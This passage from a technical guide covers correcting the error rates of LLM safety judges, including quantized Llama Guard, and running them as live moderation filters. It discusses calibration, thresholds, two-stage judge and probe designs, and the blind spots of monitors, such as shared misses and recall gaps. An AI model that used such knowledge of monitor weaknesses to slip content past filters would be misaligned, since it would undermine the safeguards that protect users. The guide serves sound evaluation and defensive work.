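In biology, the shared correction more than doubled an error that was already in the wrong direction. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler recommends checking this with Youden's J (recall plus specificity minus 1), which is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When J is close to zero, dividing by it greatly magnifies any mistake in the error rates. The weighted method handles a poor judge better because the weight it gives the judge's labels shrinks towards zero, leaving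 mostly the human labels. Its interval for biology still missed the true value.

The check detects serious problems, but passing it proves little. In maths, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were nearly tied. There is good reason to expect such differences in safety studies, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with both the attack and the judged model.

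### Two-phase sampling

A third method uses automated labels to sort all the answers into groups, and people then label a sample from each group. The overall harmful rate is the average of the groups' harmful rates, weighted by each group's share of all the answers. Suppose the researcher in the example also checks the answers against a list of refusal keywords, and people label 125 answers from each of the four resulting groups.

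| Judge | Refusal phrase | Answers | Harmful in labelled sample | Estimated harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | No | 1,200 | 75% | 900 |
| Flags | Yes | 780 | 0% | 0 |
| Passes | No | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Passes | Yes | 6,020 | 0% | 0 |

The total is 1,000 harmful answers, or 10%, and the usual formula gives a margin of about 1.3 points. The keyword list helps because it separates many of the judge's false positives from its correct flags. But the margin is too narrow, because even with no harmful answers among the 125 checked from the largest group, that group's true harmful share could still be about 2.4%, which would add 1.4 points to the total.

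Abbas and colleagues used this method for their calibrated estimates of how compression changed the judged models. They had too few labels to estimate each group's harmful share at every bit width, so they pooled the labels across bit widths and assumed that each share stayed the same. The estimates could therefore differ between bit widths only if the group sizes did.

The estimated harmful rates at 16 and 4 bits each have an interval more than 18 points wide, but the interval for their difference is less than 2 points wide. The difference looks more certain because pooling uses the same human labels for both rates, so most of the labelling uncertainty cancels out. However, the method cannot detect whether 4-bit models write worse answers within a group.

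To find out how much this matters, they ran a tipping-point analysis, which measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn the result. If the harmful share is *d* points lower at 4 bits in every group, the overall 4-bit estimate also falls by *d* points, because the groups together make up all the answers. The tipping point for a uniform shift therefore always equals the estimated change, which is why both are 2.6 points for harmful answers.

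Their 51 relevant labels were too few to rule out a shift that large. By rough scaling, a random sample would need about 5,500 labels to measure the shift to within 2.6 points. They suggest labelling the answers whose automated outcome changed between bit widths, at both widths. This would take far fewer labels, but a compressed model often writes a different answer even when the automated labels stay the same, so some of those pairs need labels too. A study of a compressed judge doesn't have this problem, because both versions classify the same text.

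### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. Suppose the raters in the example find 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly call 3% of the harmless ones harmful. They would label 12.2% of answers harmful. With more labels, every method's estimate would approach 12.2% instead of the true rate of 10%.

If three such raters labelled each answer and their errors were independent, a majority vote would lower the figure to 10.2%. A vote can't correct mistakes that the raters share, such as those caused by a vague codebook. Dorner and colleagues show that even if a cheap label matches the true one 95% of the time, the resulting rate can be five points too high or too low. They point out that this applies to crowdworkers as well as models.

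Rater errors can also differ between conditions. If raters tend to mark garbled text about weapons as harmful, a 4-bit model that writes more of it will look more dangerous than it is, even after correction. Hiding the bit width from the raters doesn't prevent this, because they are reacting to the text. Researchers can repeat the estimate with each rater's original labels to check whether the result depends on who labelled the answers.

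### Choosing what to do

| Situation | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a few hundred answers | Label everything | Correction would need nearly as many labels |
| People can label a random sample from each condition | Correct with weighted prediction-powered inference | It needs no borrowed error rates, and a weak judge does little harm |
| The labels come from a set with extra harmful or difficult answers | Correct with two-phase sampling if the sampling shares are known, otherwise with Rogan-Gladen | Plain averages of these labels would be wrong |
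| J is low, or differs clearly between conditions | Change the judge | Correction would be unstable |
| Labels exist for only one condition, or not at all | Report a range | The data cannot show which error rates are right |

A team that changes the judge can reuse its existing human labels by running the new judge on the same answers. If there are several candidate judges, the team should use half of the labels to choose one and the other half to correct the study's results.

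A range should cover every error rate the team considers realistic. If the specificity in the example could be anything from 0.88 to 0.95, the harmful rate lies between 10.0% and 17.4%, and the rise from the 16-bit original is between 0 and 7.4 percentage points. That range is too wide to support a claim that compression made the model more harmful. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

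### What a paper should disclose

Readers need the following information to check a correction or redo it:

- The judge's exact version, bit width and compression method, and separately those of the judged model.
- The serving software and its version, the batch size and the padding, since these can change a compressed model's output.
- The judge's template, policy and threshold, and whether it saw the original request.
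- How the team chose the answers to label, how many it labelled in each condition, and how well the raters agreed.
- The counts of true and false positives and negatives for each condition, with intervals for recall, specificity and J.
- The raw rate, the corrected rate and the method, including whether the conditions shared error rates.
- What the intervals cover. An interval that reflects only the number of judged answers leaves out the uncertainty in the human labels.
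- The judge's score and any human label for every answer, so that others can try a different threshold or correction.

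## Running a small judge as a filter in a live product

A live filter acts on each message as it arrives, so its mistakes affect users directly, whereas a researcher can correct a study's totals after the judging is done. Most of the filter's flags are likely to be wrong because harmful messages are rare in ordinary traffic.

### Precision when harm is rare

Suppose a product handles a million messages a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful, and the filter has a recall of 0.90. The table uses false positive rates from Meta's English tests of Llama Guard 3: 8.4% for the 4-bit 1B version and 4.0% for the 8B version.

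| | False positive rate 8.4% | False positive rate 4.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 83,916 | 39,960 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The larger judge halves the number of false positives, but about 98 of every 100 flags are still wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

With recall *s*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the general formula is

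precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 4.0% has a precision of 96%. In the product, where harmful messages are much rarer, the same judge has a precision of 2.2%. A published precision therefore means little without the prevalence of harmful messages in the test set.

Live error rates will also differ from Meta's. Safety test sets often contain harmless messages about weapons or drugs, while ordinary users mostly ask about other things, which are easier to classify. A narrow policy also helps keep false positives low. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over a month of live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of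 requests. The paper gives no human labels for those flags, so the exact false positive rate is unknown, but it was at most about 0.05% because false positives can't outnumber flags.

### OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that helps platforms find images of child sexual abuse. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026), a document about the model's training, performance and limits, has separate sections on offline evaluation, online evaluation, how to interpret precision online, and how OpenAI selected the version to launch. ROOST, which makes free moderation software and worked with OpenAI on the release, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the card explains why precision on a held-out test set can be very different from precision on real traffic.

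OpenAI compared its new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that switching would cut the number of flagged images by 48% and still catch about as many abusive ones. That would raise precision by a factor of about 1.9, which fits OpenAI's statement that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

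A comparison like this is a good way to choose between two versions of any filter, because it uses the product's real mix of content and people need to check only what at least one version flags. But it doesn't show what harmful content both versions missed, and a doubling of precision could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

Two early partners reported their own results. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags, and invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, because a ban is not the same as a confirmed flag and fal counted only high-confidence flags. Another platform couldn't use either figure to plan how many reviewers to hire.

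The card also reports recall by group. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups. Precision on live traffic could not have revealed this gap, because it is calculated only from the images that the classifier flags.

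### What a score of 0.8 means

If a judge is calibrated, 80% of the messages it scores at about 0.8 are harmful. Calibration is different from accuracy. A judge that gave every message in the example a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter.

The usual measure of how well a judge's confidence matches its accuracy is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort verdicts into bands by confidence, the probability the judge gives its own verdict, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that are right. Suppose 800 verdicts have an average confidence of 97% but only 85% are right, and another 200 have an average confidence of 70% and 65% are right. The gaps are 12 and 5 points, and their average, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band, gives an expected calibration error of 10.6 points.

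*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* measured the gap between confidence and accuracy for nine guard models on twelve datasets. Even the lowest average gaps were 14.4 points on requests, for WildGuard, and 11.4 points on answers, for MD-Judge. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts 90% to 100% confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified. The study did not compare compressed judges with their originals.

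Its researchers tried to repair the scores without retraining the judges. In temperature scaling, they divided the gap *g* between the "unsafe" and "safe" scores by a constant *T*:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

With a gap of 4, the probability is 0.98 when *T* is 1 and 0.88 when *T* is 2. Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 don't change, because the gap keeps its sign. The researchers chose *T* on one small dataset and applied it to the others. On answers, this reduced the average error by at most 3.3 points for eight of the nine models and increased it for MD-Judge.

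Contextual calibration needs no labels. The researchers gave each judge a blank text, measured how far it leaned towards "safe" or "unsafe", and corrected its other scores for that lean. This helped five of six models on requests but made seven of nine worse on answers. Llama Guard 3's average error on answers rose from 24.0 to 30.6 points. A team without labels therefore has no dependable way to correct a filter that judges answers.

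Neither method accounts for prevalence, which can matter much more. On a test set where half the messages are harmful, a calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a message is harmful. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful in the live product, those odds shrink by a factor of 999, and the chance of harm is about 0.4%. This assumes that the product's harmful and harmless messages each resemble their counterparts in the test set.

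To get scores that are right for its product, a team can fit a logistic regression to labelled live messages:

log-odds of harm = a·g + b

The slope *a* has the same role as 1/*T*, and the constant *b* adjusts for prevalence. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about ten harmful ones, so the team should label extra high-scoring messages and correct for the uneven sampling.

### Setting a threshold from costs

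With calibrated scores, the threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. If a message has a probability *p* of being harmful, flagging it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive on average, and passing it costs *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when *p* is above

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold for flagging content is a 1/201 probability of harm, or about 0.5%. For a judge calibrated on a half-harmful test set, that threshold corresponds to a much higher score, 0.83.

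Many teams leave the threshold at 0.50. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, give an example of how this can fail. If a judge scores every bad item at 0.40 and every good one at 0.10, the judge separates them perfectly at a threshold of 0.30 but catches nothing at 0.50. They were looking for errors by an apartment-leasing assistant, not for harmful content, but the arithmetic is the same. They also recommend setting minimum requirements, such as at least 80% precision and 80% recall for automated alerts. In the example of a million messages, 80% precision with 90% recall would require a false positive rate of about 0.02%.

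A team whose scores aren't calibrated can compare total costs instead. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the recall in the example from 0.90 to 0.70 and the false positive rate from 8.4% to 1%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 100 | 300 |
| False positives | 83,916 | 9,990 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 200 false positives | 103,916 | 69,990 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 500 false positives | 133,916 | 159,990 |

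The two settings are equally good when a miss is about 370 times as bad as a false positive. Nobody can say exactly how much worse a miss is, but a team can often decide whether the ratio is above or below 370.

Artificial Analysis suggests favouring specificity in consumer chat and creative tools, where blocked users get frustrated, and recall in clinical tools and child safety. How much a false positive matters also depends on what happens after the flag. Blocking a harmless message annoys a user, and sending it to a reviewer takes a person's time, but passing it to a second judge uses only some computation. The same filter can therefore use a low threshold for sending messages to a second judge and a much higher one for blocking them.

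### Adding a second judge

In a two-stage filter, a small judge screens every message and a larger one reviews the messages the first one flags. Suppose the second judge has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first judge's.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first judge | 900 | 83,916 | 1.1% |
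| Flagged by both | 855 | 839 | 50.5% |

The two-stage filter raises precision from about 1% to about 50%, and the larger judge runs on only 8.5% of the messages. If the larger judge needs eight times as much computation per message as the small one, the filter uses about a fifth of the computation needed to run the larger judge on every message.

The 50% precision is optimistic because judges tend to make the same mistakes, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found. The only harmless messages that reach the second judge are those the first wrongly flagged, such as a novelist's question about poison, and the second will probably misjudge more than 1% of them. If it wrongly flags 10%, there are 8,392 false positives and precision falls to 9%.

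A 1% false positive rate over all traffic means that the second, larger judge flags 9,990 harmless messages. In the worst case, the first judge also flags every one of them, and precision is about 8%, slightly below the 8.7% that the larger judge would achieve alone. The same published error rates are therefore compatible with a precision of 8% or 50%, and measuring the actual precision requires testing the second judge on messages that the first one has flagged.

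The 100 harmful messages that the first judge misses never reach the second, so even a perfect second judge could not raise the filter's recall above 90%. In the example, recall is 85.5%. The first judge therefore needs a low threshold, even if that sends more harmless messages to the second.

The choice of models affects how many errors the two stages share. The 4-bit Llama Guard may make the same mistakes as its 8B teacher, so using the teacher to review its flags could work less well than using an equally accurate judge from another model family.

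### What companies report about live filters

Anthropic's filter that uses the least compute starts with a probe, a small formula that computes a harm score from values the judged model has already produced internally. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27B model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4B judge. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score weights the probe's score at 0.55 and Haiku's at 0.45.

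| Filter | Computation (earlier system = 100) | Live requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate judges for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One judge that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small judge, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a judge | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Two-stage filtering explains only part of this reduction in computation. The filter with two judges needs 5.4 times less computation than the single judge, but using a newer model as the larger judge would by itself have given a threefold reduction, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else. The small judge still accounted for about 77% of the computation because it read all the traffic, while the larger judge read only about 10%. Replacing the small judge with a probe removed most of that computation, and the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger judge.

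The probe may also share fewer errors with the judge than a second judge would. On exchanges from people testing the filter, the probe's scores correlated less with the judge's than two ordinary judges' scores did with each other. Combining the probe and judge also worked better than combining two judges, although the researchers tuned the weights on the same exchanges. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate judges did. The paper doesn't report precision or recall on live traffic or test the effect of lowering a judge's bit width.

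*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a Google design in which a probe passes messages that score below one threshold, flags those above a higher one, and leaves the rest for a larger language model to decide. Widening the band between the thresholds increases the cost. Some filters send every flag to a second judge, but here a harmless message that scores above the upper threshold is flagged without a second check, so that threshold needs especially careful testing.

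OpenAI's image generator uses two layers, one that checks the request and one that checks the images, and either can block the result. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for images that broke OpenAI's rules, produced with prompts designed to cause violations.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
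| Caught by the request layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Expected to be missed by both if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |

The two layers miss few of the same violations, perhaps because one classifies text and the other classifies images. Two judges classifying the same text would probably share more misses. A language model labeled the violations, so the figures exclude any it missed. The figures also don't measure false positives, which tend to increase when either layer can block an image.

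The card's main result is that 99.1% of outputs were safe in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. These rates include all the images that broke no rule, so thinking mode can have a slightly higher rate even though its filters missed three times as large a share of the violations.

### Speed and on-device filters

A filter can often check a request while the main model starts work, so the user may not notice the delay. Checking an answer is harder, because the product may have to hold back text until the judge has checked it. Artificial Analysis measured how long guard models took on 450 requests, sent one at a time to data-centre graphics processors after 20 warm-up requests. This is a fair way to compare models, but it doesn't show how long they take on cheaper hardware or when many users send requests at once.

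Average latency is also misleading for two-stage filters. If the first judge takes 20 milliseconds and the second takes 500, the average in the running example is about 62 milliseconds, but the one message in twelve that goes through both judges takes 520. The latency of the slowest 5% of messages is therefore a better measure of what users will notice than the average.

Some filters score an answer continuously as the model writes it, which gives them many chances to make a false positive. Anthropic's probe uses a moving average of its scores so that one odd token can't stop a harmless answer. The averaging also makes the probe react slightly later when an answer turns harmful.

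A judge can also run on the user's device. Meta's 4-bit Llama Guard takes up about 440 MB. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* reports that in a 2024 test on a Motorola phone's CPU, the model produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens per second. The verdict comes at the start of the output, so nearly all the delay is the wait for the first token. The paper doesn't give the length of the input text, and a longer conversation would take longer to process. Newer phones are probably faster.

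A judge that runs on the phone keeps messages private and works without a connection, but the company loses some ways to catch errors. The company can't send doubtful messages to a larger judge on a server, or audit messages the filter passed, unless users agree to share them. Users who don't install updates will also keep running old versions. An on-device filter therefore needs more testing before launch, on several phone models and in each language.

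### Monitoring after launch

User complaints and reviewers' decisions expose false positives, but few people report a harmful answer they wanted, so a team has to check messages the filter passed to find harmful content it missed.

Simple random audits are rarely enough. In the example with two judges, 145 harmful messages get through each day, about one in every 6,900 that pass. Reviewers would have to read roughly 69,000 passed messages to find ten harmful ones. If they read 3,000 and found none, the result would still be consistent with a true harmful share of up to 0.1%, the same as with no filter.

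The larger judge can narrow the search. If the team runs it on a random tenth of the messages that the first judge passed, it checks about 91,500 messages and flags around 925, including nine or ten of the ten harmful ones if the errors are independent. Reviewers can read 925 messages in a few days. The extra run roughly doubles the larger judge's workload, so a team might do it one day a month. People should still label some messages chosen at random, because this method can't find harm that both judges miss. The team can also regularly feed known harmful examples through the live system to check that nothing has broken.

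The flag rate is a poor measure of how much traffic is harmful. If harmful messages doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, the share flagged by the first judge would rise only from 8.48% to 8.56%, because almost all its flags are false positives. A rise of one percentage point in its false positive rate would change the flag rate about twelve times as much. The number of messages flagged by both judges is a better measure, since it would rise by about 50% if harm doubled. Tracking this number separately for each language and category makes it easier to find the cause of a change. Reviewers can then label a sample of the new flags to check whether harm has increased.

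Any change to the judge's bit width or serving software needs another test with paired verdicts before the new version replaces the old one. A team can do this on live traffic with a shadow run, in which the new version judges every message but its verdicts have no effect. Anthropic ran its new filter this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

A judge also needs to be retested when the model it judges changes, even if the judge stays the same. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* reports that WildGuard's calibration error was 9.2 points on answers from one model and 37.3 on answers from another. A probe depends even more on the judged model, because it reads that model's internal values, which quantization changes. A team that moves its chatbot from 16 bits to 4 should therefore retest the probe and may have to retrain it.
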